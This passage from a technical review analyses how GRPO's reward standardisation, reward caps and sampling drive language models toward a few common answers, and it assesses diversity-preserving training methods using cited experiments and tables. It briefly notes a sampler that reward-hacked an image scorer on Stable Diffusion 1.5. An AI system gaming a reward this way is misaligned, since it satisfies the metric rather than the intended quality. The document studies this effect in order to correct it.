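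The sea-poem example shows when this happens. If a group contains one answer each of A, B, C and E, the log-sigmoid advantages are 0.46, 0.60, 0.67 and −1.73. E accounts for most of the spread, and the three good poems get nearly equal credit. If D replaces E, A gets −1.44 and C gets 1.27. The gap between A and C grows from 0.21 to 2.71, although neither poem has changed. At the log-sigmoid's optimum for beta = 0.5, about 98% of groups of eight would contain no E. The transform therefore stops working once the model rarely fails, which is when the flat part of the curve is supposed to matter.

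Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation also changes the effect of beta, because it has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying beta by the standard deviation. In the group with A, B, C and D, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a beta of 0.5 acts like 0.05, and the exact formula then gives C 74% of the answers. As C becomes more common, the rewards in a group get closer together, so the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty weakens further.

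When a group contains only two reward levels, standardisation cancels out the size of the gap between them. With six C poems and two B poems, each C gets +0.58 and each B gets −1.73. Training treats B as a failure, even though the log-sigmoid rates it only 0.08 below C. In a group of two, the better answer always gets +1 and the other −1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that GRPO's objective for such groups depends on how often one answer outscores another and not on the margin. A strictly increasing transform therefore has no effect on these groups, however flat it is.

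Standardisation amplifies noise in the reward model in the same way. If four poems are equally good, any spread in their scores is error, and standardisation scales that error up to the size of a real difference in quality. The log-sigmoid was meant to prevent this. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that the minimum error in a prompt's estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, other things being equal.

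### Why caps and verdicts keep their ties

A pass-or-fail reward has no small gaps to enlarge. In a group of eight with six passes, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so every pass gets +0.58 and every fail gets −1.73. For a pass rate p, *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the general formulas:

advantage of a pass = √((1 − p) / p)

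advantage of a fail = −√(p / (1 − p))

A, B, C and D all get the first value, so no update is designed to favour one of them over the others. Capping the reward at 2 gives the same result, because all four reach the cap exactly.

The divisor still varies, but not by much. In a group of eight answers where some pass and some fail, it lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the largest value is 1.51 times the smallest (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*). Dividing by it is roughly like making beta two to three times smaller, which raises the pass rate but doesn't change the mix of passing answers.

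Rewards that average several verdicts lose this protection. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained models to recommend films and books, using people's replies to requests on Reddit. One possible reward for a title is the share of people who named it. Suppose 40 people replied and only one recommendation in the group matches a title that any of them named. If just one person named it, its reward is 1/40 and the rest get 0. After standardisation, it gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. Similarly, if a panel of 40 judges voted on poems, a poem with 39 votes would count as a failure in a group where the others had 40.

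A cap causes a similar problem just below its limit. If seven answers reach the cap of 2 and one scores 1.9, that one gets −2.65, the same as E would get in its place. A good answer that a judge wrongly fails is penalised just as heavily. If the judge fails 2% of good answers, about 15% of groups of eight good answers will include at least one false failure. These mistakes would average out across kinds of poem if they were random, but a judge that fails A slightly more often than C would create a strong preference for C.

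### When every answer passes

If all eight answers pass, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The reward then has no effect on the update, though a KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the model towards the base model. The same happens when all eight fail. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these silent groups and give their probability for a pass rate p:

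probability of a silent group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

For the sea poem, the chance that all eight answers get the same score is under 2% at the base pass rate of 0.6, 50% at 0.917 and 92% at 0.99. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 216,000 mathematics problems, taking each problem's pass rate from 64 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model. With groups of eight, all the attempts would score the same in 44% of groups. Drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%.

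Silent groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, are a serious problem when the model can't yet do the task. Verma's first run earned a reward of exactly zero for 156 steps because every answer failed. A later run, on a 32-billion-parameter model, had zero reward and zero loss on 70% of its steps. Verma nearly stopped it because it looked broken, but the model was learning normally from the mixed groups. Verma recommends recording the share of silent groups from the first step, and counting all-fail and all-pass groups separately.

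Verma's main remedy is a reward with more levels, so that scores within a group differ more often. On open-ended prompts this helps below the threshold, where one bad poem can be worse than another. Above the threshold it would bring back the preference for C that the flat reward removed. A silent group of eight good poems is the intended result, though the computing time spent writing them is wasted. DAPO avoids this waste by discarding silent groups and sampling others. Another method adds artificial failures to a group in which everything passed. By the formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), one added failure gives each of eight passes an advantage of 0.33, and two give 0.47. The paper also reports that a larger advantage does not lead to better performance. On the sea poem, adding failures would make whichever poems the group happened to contain more likely, and so could favour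 the more common ones.

### Limiting or removing the division

GRPO implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor, such as the 0.0001 that Li, Jiang and colleagues use. This prevents division by zero, but when the standard deviation is 0.047 it changes the advantages by only 0.2%. To have a substantial effect, a floor would need to be comparable in size to the gaps that the designer considers important. The next table applies a floor of 0.5 to the four answers from the first table.

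| Treatment | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full standardisation | −1.64 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Divisor never below 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mean subtracted, no division | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The floor would not change the group with A, B, C and E, because that group's standard deviation of 1.25 is above the floor. Training would still push strongly against bad answers and only weakly favour some good answers over others. Li, Jiang and colleagues also tried a divisor computed over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps small reward gaps small as long as other prompts still have large ones.

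A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which restores the reward's original scale and the optimum that the exact formula describes. It still needs a KL penalty, because without one even a tiny preference for C would eventually dominate, though more slowly than with the division. Dropping the division also slows learning where passes are rare. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single pass probability, GRPO raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, compared with 0.88 without the division.

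### What experiments have measured

The advantages above follow from arithmetic and hold for any model, but how much they matter in a trained network has to be measured. The closest test on open-ended prompts used raw scores, not flattened ones. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight answers per prompt and a learned reward model. They ran GRPO with and without dividing by the standard deviation.

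| Model | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate, creative writing | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |

Removing the division by the batch's standard deviation improved both quality and variety, but it recovered only about 6% of the variety lost in training, so most of the loss with raw scores has other causes. The division should matter more for a log-sigmoid, whose gaps between good answers are much smaller, but this experiment did not test that. When Li, Zhang and colleagues also rewarded answers for differing in meaning, removing the division raised the number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49. Removing the division had little effect on mathematics with pass-or-fail rewards, as the divisor's narrow range would suggest.

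In *Pref-GRPO*, a paper on image generation, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the inflation of small gaps its best-known name, "illusory advantage". They trained an image model with each of two reward models that often rate similar pictures almost equally. The scores kept rising while the pictures became too dark under one reward model and oversaturated under the other. Image quality collapsed sooner, at around step 160, under the reward model with the more tightly bunched scores. This fits their explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, since the two reward models could differ in other ways.

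They instead compare the pictures in pairs and use each picture's share of wins as its reward. On their benchmark of how well images follow a prompt, this scored 69.5, against 63.6 for training with the better of the two reward models and 61.3 before training. Converting that reward model's scores into win shares gave 64.3 and greatly reduced the darkening. Win shares prevent one outlier from dominating a group, but they don't make the rewards flat again. If a judge ranks eight equally good pictures without ties, the standardised advantages always run from −1.53 to 1.53.

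Two further experiments confirm that the division can change what a model learns. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated where training with a diversity bonus should settle when two answers remain in use. For groups of four, the division moved the predicted balance point from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.695. Ye and colleagues trained a model to forecast events, with a reward for accurate probabilities. The division made the probabilities less accurate but left the model's top choice about equally accurate, so a test of the top choice alone could miss the damage.

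Fractional rewards have also caused a training run to fail. When Li, Jiang and colleagues standardised the averaged reward on a 3-billion-parameter model without controlling answer length, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. With length control, a 2-billion-parameter model trained normally on the same reward, and dividing within each group improved its results. They therefore regard the 40-fold inflation as a worst case rather than typical.

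## Why training can still settle on one answer when many score the same

GRPO's standardisation preserves ties, so every passing answer in a group gets the same advantage. But the model writes some kinds of answer more often than others, so the common kinds get more updates and, over many steps, crowd out the rest. This can happen even when the reward is perfectly flat and the judge never makes a mistake.

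### One number per answer

The effect is easiest to see in a model that has a single adjustable number, called a logit, for each kind of answer. The probability of answer i is exp(hᵢ), where hᵢ is its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the answers. Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its effect on the average reward. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, derive the rule for a model that mixes several fixed behaviours:

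change in logit i = step size × pᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward)

The sea-poem example fits this description, because the five kinds of poem are fixed and training only changes how often each one appears. With a pass-or-fail reward, the average is 0.6 and the bracket is 0.4 for A, B, C and D. But pᵢ differs, so A's logit rises by 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 and B's by 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06, even though both earn the same reward.

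The next table shows one step of size 1. The last two columns show a multiplicative update, which multiplies each probability by exp(step size × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

| Kind | Before | Logit change, gradient step | After | Logit change, multiplicative step | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | +0.12 | 0.35 | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.15 | +0.06 | 0.16 | +0.40 | 0.20 |
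| C | 0.10 | +0.04 | 0.11 | +0.40 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.05 | +0.02 | 0.05 | +0.40 | 0.07 |
| E | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.33 | −0.60 | 0.20 |

The gradient step raises the ratio of A to B from 2 to 2.12, while the multiplicative step leaves it at exactly 2. The reward is the same in both cases, so the increase comes from the update rule.

### How far the drift goes

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if one of two equally rewarded top answers starts out more common than the other, the ratio between them keeps growing for as long as training continues. Their proof uses the quantity 1 / exp(hᵢ), where hᵢ is the logit of answer i. Over any stretch of training, this quantity falls by the same amount for every passing answer. If the logits start at the logarithms of the base probabilities, A's value starts at 3.3 and B's at 6.7. By the time A's has fallen to 0.5, B's is still 3.8, so A is nearly eight times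 as common as B.

The table shows the sea-poem example along this path, with small exact steps and no KL penalty. Shares are calculated among passing answers only.

| Pass rate | A | B | C | D | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50% | 25% | 17% | 8% | 3.3 |
| 0.90 | 62% | 20% | 12% | 6% | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 80% | 11% | 6% | 3% | 2.0 |
| 0.999 | 92% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 1.4 |

In the limit, A's probability approaches 1. The logit changes at each step sum to zero, so as E's logit falls without bound, the sum of the passing logits must rise without bound. Only A's logit can do this, because the other passing answers' reciprocals always stay a fixed distance above A's.

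The drift happens only while some answers fail, and at a pass rate of 0.99 the bracket has shrunk to 0.01. Most of the drift therefore happens on prompts that the model often fails at the start of training. If the base model had failed only 5% of the time, with the same mix of passing answers, A would have reached 61% at a pass rate of 0.99 instead of 80%.

A KL penalty works against the drift, but not at first, because its gradient is zero while the model still matches the base model. Suppose training without a penalty has reached the 0.99 row. Adding a penalty with beta = 0.1 would then lower A's logit and raise B's. With beta = 0.01, A's logit would keep rising 2.5 times as fast as B's. The exact optimum has the base proportions at either setting, but with beta = 0.01 training first moves a long way away from them. This may partly explain why Dymetman's three-token model collapsed at small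 beta even when it could represent the filtered distribution.

Training also drifts when rewards are only nearly flat, and it can drift toward an answer with a lower score. Under the log-sigmoid with its reference at 1, C scores higher than A, but in the first step A's logit rises 2.4 times as much as C's because the model writes A three times as often. Early training therefore favors the most common acceptable poem over the best one. Without a KL penalty, C would eventually overtake A.

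### Why not use the multiplicative update?

Evolutionary game theory has long used the multiplicative update to describe how types in a population grow according to their fitness. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that the update amounts to adding each answer's value directly to its logit. Gradient ascent becomes the same update if the size of a step is measured by the change in the probabilities instead of the change in the logits, a method known as natural gradient.

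But training can't compute the update for every answer and has to estimate it from samples. To give D the same logit change as A on average, each D poem the algorithm draws must count for more, because it draws them less often. The correction is one over the probability, so 3.3 for A and 20 for D. In the ordinary gradient, the factor pᵢ cancels this correction. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) identifies this difference as the reason the sampled multiplicative update is noisier. For a whole poem, whose exact wording has a tiny probability, the correction would be enormous. Ordinary gradient training is steadier because it leaves rare answers mostly uncorrected, which also causes the drift.

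*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) uses multiplicative dynamics and concludes that GRPO leaves the ratio between two correct answers unchanged, apart from noise. Lochab and colleagues use one logit per solution and conclude that the ratio grows. Each conclusion is correct for its own model, but a real network has no separate logit for each answer, and all answers share its parameters. Suppose there are two kinds of poem, A and B, and A poems turn up twice as often. If an update on one A poem mostly makes other A poems likelier, then A gets about twice as much reinforcement as B. The ratio would hold steady only if each update on a rarer kind moved its probability proportionally further, and ordinary gradient descent has no mechanism for that. The one-logit model is therefore probably more accurate about the direction of the drift, though not about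 its speed.

### What sampling adds

GRPO updates the model from a small group of answers at a time. In the one-logit model, because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the logit for each kind of poem changes by the step size times the sum of the advantages of the samples of that kind. Suppose a group of eight contains three A poems, one B, one C and three E's. Each passing poem gets an advantage of +0.77 and each failing poem −1.29, so with a step size of 0.1, A's logit rises by 0.23, B's and C's rise by 0.08, and D's doesn't change. D's share of the passing answers drops from 8.3% to 7.2% only because the group contained no D poem.

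Lochab and colleagues describe the process as a cycle. The model draws common solutions more often, the gradient adds up their advantages, and the higher probability means that it draws them more often still. They give the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio between two correct answers as

step size × advantage of a pass × group size × (p₁ − p₂)

The gap between the two probabilities is self-reinforcing. This has been compared with Pólya's urn, where each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour, so early luck has a lasting effect. The comparison understates the problem, because a standard urn usually settles on a random mix of colours, while training can settle almost entirely on one answer.

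Rare answers eventually drop out of the samples. A group of eight contains at least one D poem 34% of the time when D's probability is 5%, but only 8% of the time at 1% and 0.8% at 0.1%. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible once an answer's probability is far below one over the group size. That is slightly too strong, since a D poem sampled in a group with some failures would get as much credit as any single A poem. But at 0.1%, D appears in only about one group in 125, and A becomes more likely in between.

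They tested the cycle by training a model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, using GRPO for 300 steps with no KL penalty. They ran five random seeds from each of three starting points.

| Starting ratio of the three correct outputs | Final entropy among them, as a share of the maximum | Which output won |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 16% | The commonest, in all five runs |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | 32% | The commonest, in all five runs |
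| 1 : 1 : 1 | Collapsed in every run | One output in three runs, the others in one each |

An entropy of 16% of the maximum corresponds to an effective number of 1.2 answers out of three, and 32% to 1.4. The model's total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so the reward curve would not have shown this loss of variety.

If three correct answers start out equally common, training with exact gradients would keep them that way. Here, one answer happened to appear slightly more often in an early group of samples, and the cycle amplified that lead until the model collapsed onto that answer. A developer therefore can't prevent collapse by starting from a perfectly balanced model.

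A multiplicative update alone would not keep the answers varied either. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that even when the update favours no correct answer over another, noise from small batches makes the ratios between them wander until the model settles on one or a few. Biologists use the same kind of mathematics for small populations, in which a gene variant with no advantage can still take over by chance. Larger batches slow the wandering, since the noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, but stopping it requires a term in the objective that restores the mix. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also find that STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, favours the more common answer even under multiplicative dynamics.

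### Pushing rare correct answers harder

The repairs that follow all keep the pass-or-fail verdict and change how the update treats the answers that pass. In UCPO (Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization), Lochab and colleagues' method for an even spread, the objective is

log(pass rate) − τ × KL(even spread, current mix of correct answers)

where τ sets the strength of the second term. In the gradient, each correct answer's weight is (1 − τ) times its current share of the correct answers plus τ times an equal share. With their default of τ = 0.2, the weights on A, B, C and D change from 50%, 25%, 17% and 8% to 45%, 25%, 18% and 12%.

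This correction is mild. In the one-logit model, A's lead over B grows until the pass rate exceeds 1 − τ, or 80%, and then starts to shrink. The version that runs inside GRPO also has no effect when every answer in a group passes, because it redistributes the advantage that passing answers would have received, and in that case there is none. The correction would therefore rarely act on a prompt where almost every answer is acceptable.

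Because a solution's true share is unknown, the method weights each sampled answer by the inverse of its probability relative to the other correct answers in the group. For long texts, these probabilities can differ by factors of thousands. The formula as written then gives nearly all of the extra weight to the least likely answer. With five correct answers and τ = 0.2, that answer would get a weight of 0.36 and the others 0.16 each.

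Lochab and colleagues trained on 10,000 competition problems, with eight answers per problem. The table shows the rates of success in one attempt (Pass@1) and of at least one success in 64 attempts (Pass@64), averaged over their five benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, Pass@1 | UCPO, Pass@1 | GRPO, Pass@64 | UCPO, Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
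| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

UCPO had the best average Pass@64 on all three models, but it beat the strongest of five other variety-preserving methods by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. Its largest gain over GRPO was 13.3 points, or four problems out of thirty, for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME competition. On the smallest model, setting τ to 0.5 brought Pass@64 below GRPO's. Lochab and colleagues attribute this to large, noisy weights on unlikely answers.

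They also measured variety among correct solutions only, as the average share of a solution's equations that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. UCPO raised this share from 0.182 to 0.215, while an ordinary entropy bonus, which rewards spread over all answers, lowered it to 0.154. In the toy experiment, the same bonus kept probability spread across the three correct outputs but also moved probability to the wrong ones. Under GRPO, when every answer in a group passes, the bonus is the only term left in the update, and it pushes towards failures as readily as towards neglected good answers.

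### Treating correct and incorrect answers differently

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) divides the loss of variety into two biases. Selection bias arises because samples are finite. Training can reinforce only the correct answers it has drawn and checked, and it is more likely to have drawn common ones. In a sample of eight sea poems, A turns up 94% of the time and D 34%. Reinforcement bias is the paper's finding that, even when every correct answer is known, each one gains probability in proportion to what it had. But these gains produce the filtered distribution, which keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers, so only selection bias makes the mix of correct answers narrower than the base model's.

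Their remedy, differential smoothing, adjusts the advantage according to the answer's log-probability:

correct answer: advantage − γₚ × log(probability)

incorrect answer: advantage + γₙ × log(probability)

Since log-probabilities are negative, an unlikely correct answer gets a larger bonus, and an unlikely wrong answer gets a larger penalty. In the version that uses base-model probabilities and a KL penalty, the optimal probability of a correct answer is exactly proportional to its base probability raised to the power 1 − γₚ / beta. Setting γₚ to half of beta reduces A's advantage over D from 6:1 to about 2.4:1, and setting it equal to beta makes the four kinds equally likely. If γₚ is above beta, the acceptable answers that were rarest in the base model become the most common. The bonus also grows with length, because each extra word lowers an answer's probability.

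Gai and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining three or four given numbers to reach a target, and on mathematics benchmarks with several models. On Countdown, a 3-billion-parameter model gained about 4 points at every number of attempts. On mathematics, the gains over GRPO were 0.2 to 2.9 points with one attempt and 0.5 to 6.7 points with 64.

The comparison with the base model shows that the loss of variety can become visible late. The figures are changes in success rate from the base model, in percentage points.

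| Attempts per problem | GRPO | Differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

GRPO outperformed the base model until somewhere between 2,000 and 3,000 attempts, so a test with a few dozen samples would have missed the solutions GRPO lost. Differential smoothing did slightly worse than GRPO at 64 attempts here, and its advantage was clearest at the smallest and largest numbers of attempts.

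They also tested when encouraging variety helps. On four tasks, they counted the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem and measured how an ordinary entropy bonus changed the success rate over eight attempts. The bonus lowered the success rate by 9.0% on logic puzzles, which averaged 1.5 solutions, and by 6.0% on mathematics problems, which averaged 3.7. It raised the rate by 1.0% on an easier version of Countdown, which averaged 6.5 solutions, and by 3.4% on the full version, which averaged 15.7. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but this trend is the closest the work comes to evidence about prompts with many right answers.

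### Giving the update a target

Learning Advantage Distributions, or *LAD* (Li and Li, 2026), tries to carry out the multiplicative update with an ordinary network. Its target is the best policy within a limited distance of the current one. That policy multiplies each answer's current probability by exp(advantage / η), where η controls the step size, and then rescales. Answers with equal advantages therefore keep the same relative probabilities. For the sea poem with η = 1, every pass is multiplied by 2.26 and every fail by 0.29 before rescaling, so the pass rate rises from 60% to 92% and A remains twice as common as B.

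Training then minimises a measure of distance between the model and this target. Unlike in GRPO, the push on an answer weakens as its probability approaches the target and stops when it gets there. A gets more pushes at first because it appears more often in the samples, but it reaches its target sooner, and B can then catch up. This takes several updates on the same samples, and Li and Li make eight in their mathematics runs. Each target is set relative to the current model, so if noise shifts the mix of answers, the next target starts from the shifted mix rather than the original one. UCPO and a KL penalty would both counteract that shift.

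Li and Li first tested LAD on a problem with 50 options whose advantages formed three peaks. They gave GRPO a KL penalty so that it had the same theoretical optimum as LAD. After 4,000 steps, LAD had reproduced all three peaks, while GRPO had put its probability on a single option. Because the two objectives shared an optimum, the difference must come from how each one updates the policy during training.

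On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B trained with LAD averaged 40.1% accuracy per attempt and solved 65.8% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 37.3% and 57.4% with GRPO. Another 7-billion-parameter model gained much less on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. With LAD, it averaged 33.5% per attempt and solved 52.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 32.5% and 51.3% with GRPO.

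The variety results need more caution. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, LAD's answers repeated fewer four-word sequences than GRPO's (a distinctness score of 0.44 against 0.29), and a GPT-4 judge rated their reasoning as more varied (2.58 against 2.04). But these scores cover all the answers, and only about 20% of the model's attempts at the 2024 problems and 9% at the 2025 problems were correct, so most of the variety Li and Li measured was among wrong answers. Lochab and colleagues' equation count is better evidence because it excludes failed attempts.

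### From mathematics to open-ended prompts

The training evidence for these repairs comes from mathematics, code and number puzzles, where a program can check each answer. The argument for the drift requires only answers that earn the same reward, unequal starting frequencies and some failures to learn from. Requests for poems or advice meet all of these conditions, so we can reasonably infer, though not confirm, that the same drift narrows a model's poems.

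These repairs are harder to apply to open-ended prompts. Li and Li note that creative writing and open-ended dialogue may need additional mechanisms to ensure a good reward signal. UCPO and differential smoothing both give extra credit to unlikely answers that pass. In mathematics, such an answer is normally an unusual solution. With a learned judge, it may be a strange text that the judge wrongly accepted, and extra credit would teach the model to write more like it. LAD gives no extra credit, so it should be less prone to this problem, though it would still reinforce the judge's mistakes.

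Both bonuses also depend on the probability of the exact text, while readers care about the kind of poem. A long poem of kind A can be less probable than a short one of kind D, and would then get the larger bonus even though the model already overuses kind A. In their theory, Lochab and colleagues count by reasoning strategy, but doing this for poems would require defining when two poems take the same approach.

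Studies of open-ended writing have found that answers become less varied after preference training. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar cite work in which aligned versions of Llama 2 had three to six times less token-level entropy on storytelling and idea generation, with outputs clustered around a few themes. That training used ordinary preference rewards, which favour some good answers over others, so we can't tell from this result how much of the narrowing came from the reward and how much from drift among equally scored answers.

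## Measured variety with a reward cap alone and with an added diversity term

A reward cap removes the incentive to prefer some good answers to others, but it does not prevent drift towards common answers during training. A cap alone should keep answers varied if the incentive causes most of the loss of variety, but developers need a term that rewards variety directly if drift is the main cause. The most direct test of a cap alone comes from image generation and involves no training.

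### A cap on an image sampler

Zhai and colleagues ran this test as a check on SatisDive, their method for producing four images that all reach a minimum score, or floor. They started from DAS, a sampler that steers partly generated images towards higher reward and replaces worse candidates with copies of better ones. They changed every score r to min(r, floor), so that improving an image past the floor no longer raised its score, and kept DAS's other settings the same.

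The base model was SANA-1.6B, and the 499 prompts came from the Pick-a-Pic collection. The scores came from ImageReward, a reward model for images. The floor was 1.19, the median score of the base model's images over all prompts. Variety is the average DreamSim distance over the six pairs in each batch of four images, where DreamSim is a learned measure of how different two images look to people. HPSv3 is a second reward model that was not used in the steering. The tolerance in the last three rows sets how far an image may fall below the best in its batch before SatisDive treats it as poor.

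| Method | Images at or above the floor | Average score of the worst of four | Variety (DreamSim) | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.0% | 0.41 | 0.706 | 7.53 |
| DAS | 59.9% | 1.10 | 0.016 | 7.72 |
| DAS with the cap | 57.7% | 1.06 | 0.066 | 7.65 |
| SatisDive, tolerance 0.75 | 67.4% | 1.13 | 0.658 | 7.63 |
| SatisDive, tolerance 0.5 | 69.6% | 1.20 | 0.633 | 7.67 |
| SatisDive, tolerance 0.3 | 73.5% | 1.29 | 0.591 | 7.74 |

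The cap recovered only about 7% of the variety that DAS had lost relative to the base model. In theory, a strong reward with a cap leads to something close to the filtered distribution, which should be much more varied than the capped sampler's images were. One reason is that 42% of those images finished below the floor, where the cap has no effect. Another is probably that most of the copying happens before the cap takes effect. DAS copies candidates only when their weights are very unequal, which should be rare once all four have reached the cap. Most copying therefore probably happens while the half-formed images still score below the floor, and the candidates may already be near-duplicates when the reward goes flat.

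SatisDive also uses a saturating reward. At set points during generation, it estimates what each finished image will look like, scores it, and sets a cutoff at the best score in the batch minus the tolerance. The reward term is the log-sigmoid of how far each score is above or below that cutoff. The diversity term applies the same curve to the average distance between the images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images score well. In the second half of the process, SatisDive replaces any image that seems unlikely to reach the cutoff with a copy of a better one. Random steps afterwards make the two images differ slightly. On another image model, FLUX.1-dev, the final distance between them averaged 0.195.

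The diversity term probably explains little of the gap between 0.066 and 0.658. In the method's own ablation on FLUX.1-dev, removing the term lowered DreamSim only from 0.56 to 0.54, whereas DAS scored 0.059 on the same model. Removing the late copying raised DreamSim to 0.68, but the average score fell to 9.65, the same as the base model's. On that model, nearly all the gain in reward came from copying good images over bad ones, and the batches stayed varied mainly because SatisDive otherwise interfered so little. These results suggest that a saturating reward kept most of the variety with a gentle sampler but almost none with an aggressive one.

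The gains were smaller on held-out scores. At a tolerance of 0.3, SatisDive tripled the average score of the worst image, but it raised HPSv3 only from 7.53 to 7.74 and PickScore, a third reward model, from 21.93 to 21.97. FK steering, the copying method from the example of the two colliding viruses, scored higher on both (7.98 and 22.06) but with much less variety (0.254). On an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, DAS clearly hacked the reward, putting 84% of its images above the floor while HPSv3 fell from 5.77 to −4.01. SatisDive raised HPSv3 to between 6.24 and 6.57.

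Zhai and colleagues also prove that filtered distributions give the best trade-off between a guaranteed minimum reward and diversity. Their proof assumes that diversity depends only on which images are possible, not on how often each appears. By that standard, a model that wrote poem A 99.7% of the time and B, C and D 0.1% each would be as diverse as the filtered distribution. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the kind of collapse that matters to users, and the DreamSim measurements are better evidence.

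The cap test is weak evidence about text. A language model normally writes each answer separately, so it never copies one half-written answer over another, and the collapse within a batch of four has no exact counterpart in text generation. Reinforcement learning has a slower version of this problem, since common answers get more updates and become more common. A cap does not stop either process. The test also used the same floor for every prompt, which suits some prompts badly, as Wang and colleagues found with a constant reference for the log-sigmoid.

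### A saturating reward alone on text

A controlled test would train the same language model twice, once on raw scores and once on capped ones, and count the distinct acceptable answers each version gives to each prompt. The language model studies in this section all either omit one of these training runs or change something besides the cap.

The closest is an ablation in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a study of diversity training named after the prompt "Name a shade of blue". It trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with GRPO and the quality reward

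quality reward = μ × tanh((score − threshold) / scale)

where μ sets the size of the reward. The tanh curve is a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1, so this reward flattens at both ends. One run apparently used this reward without any payment for diversity. The average embedding distance between answers to a prompt was 0.131 after training and 0.132 before. The Vendi score, an effective number of answers that counts similar answers as partly the same, went from 1.83 to 1.82.

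Training on this saturating reward therefore did not measurably reduce variety, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues' raw-score run cut the number of distinct answers per prompt by more than half. But the two runs used different models, prompts and measures. Qwen3-8B also had little variety left to lose, with fewer than two effective answers per prompt. Its average accuracy on general benchmarks rose only from 62.9% to 63.2%, so training may have changed the model very little. Without a raw-score run in the same setting, the ablation can't show that flattening the reward preserved variety, only that it did not restore variety that earlier training had removed.

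### Paying for difference above the threshold

Most attempts to raise variety use the threshold as a gate. An answer must be good enough to earn any credit for being different, and beyond that point, difference earns more than further quality. The full method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, called MoDA, uses

reward = quality reward + 100 × gate × distance to the nearest other answer + penalties

The gate is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. For each prompt, the model writes six answers, each under a different instruction such as "You are role 3". The distance between two answers is (1 − cosine similarity of their embeddings) / 2. Using the distance to the nearest answer instead of the average distance means that a near-duplicate earns almost nothing, even if the rest of the group is very different.

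The threshold comes from five answers that the untrained model wrote to the same prompt:

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − mean score)

This threshold adapts to each prompt, but it depends on the scores of the reference answers. Suppose the five reference poems were three of kind A, one B and one C, with scores of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The threshold would be 2 + 1.4α, so any positive α would exclude A, the most common acceptable kind. If one of the five had been an E, the threshold would be much lower, and all the acceptable kinds would normally pass.

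The ablation compares the gate with a plain weighted sum of quality and diversity. Accuracy is the model's average over seven general benchmarks when it answers under the role instructions.

| Training | Accuracy | Embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, role instructions only | 56.6% | 0.145 | 1.90 |
| Quality reward only | 61.8% | 0.131 | 1.82 |
| Diversity reward only | 10.7% | 0.993 | 9.77 |
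| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 68.0% | 0.204 | 2.33 |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 5.7% | 0.976 | 9.64 |
| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 5.4% | 0.970 | 8.75 |
| Gate, diversity weight 100 | 71.6% | 0.257 | 2.69 |

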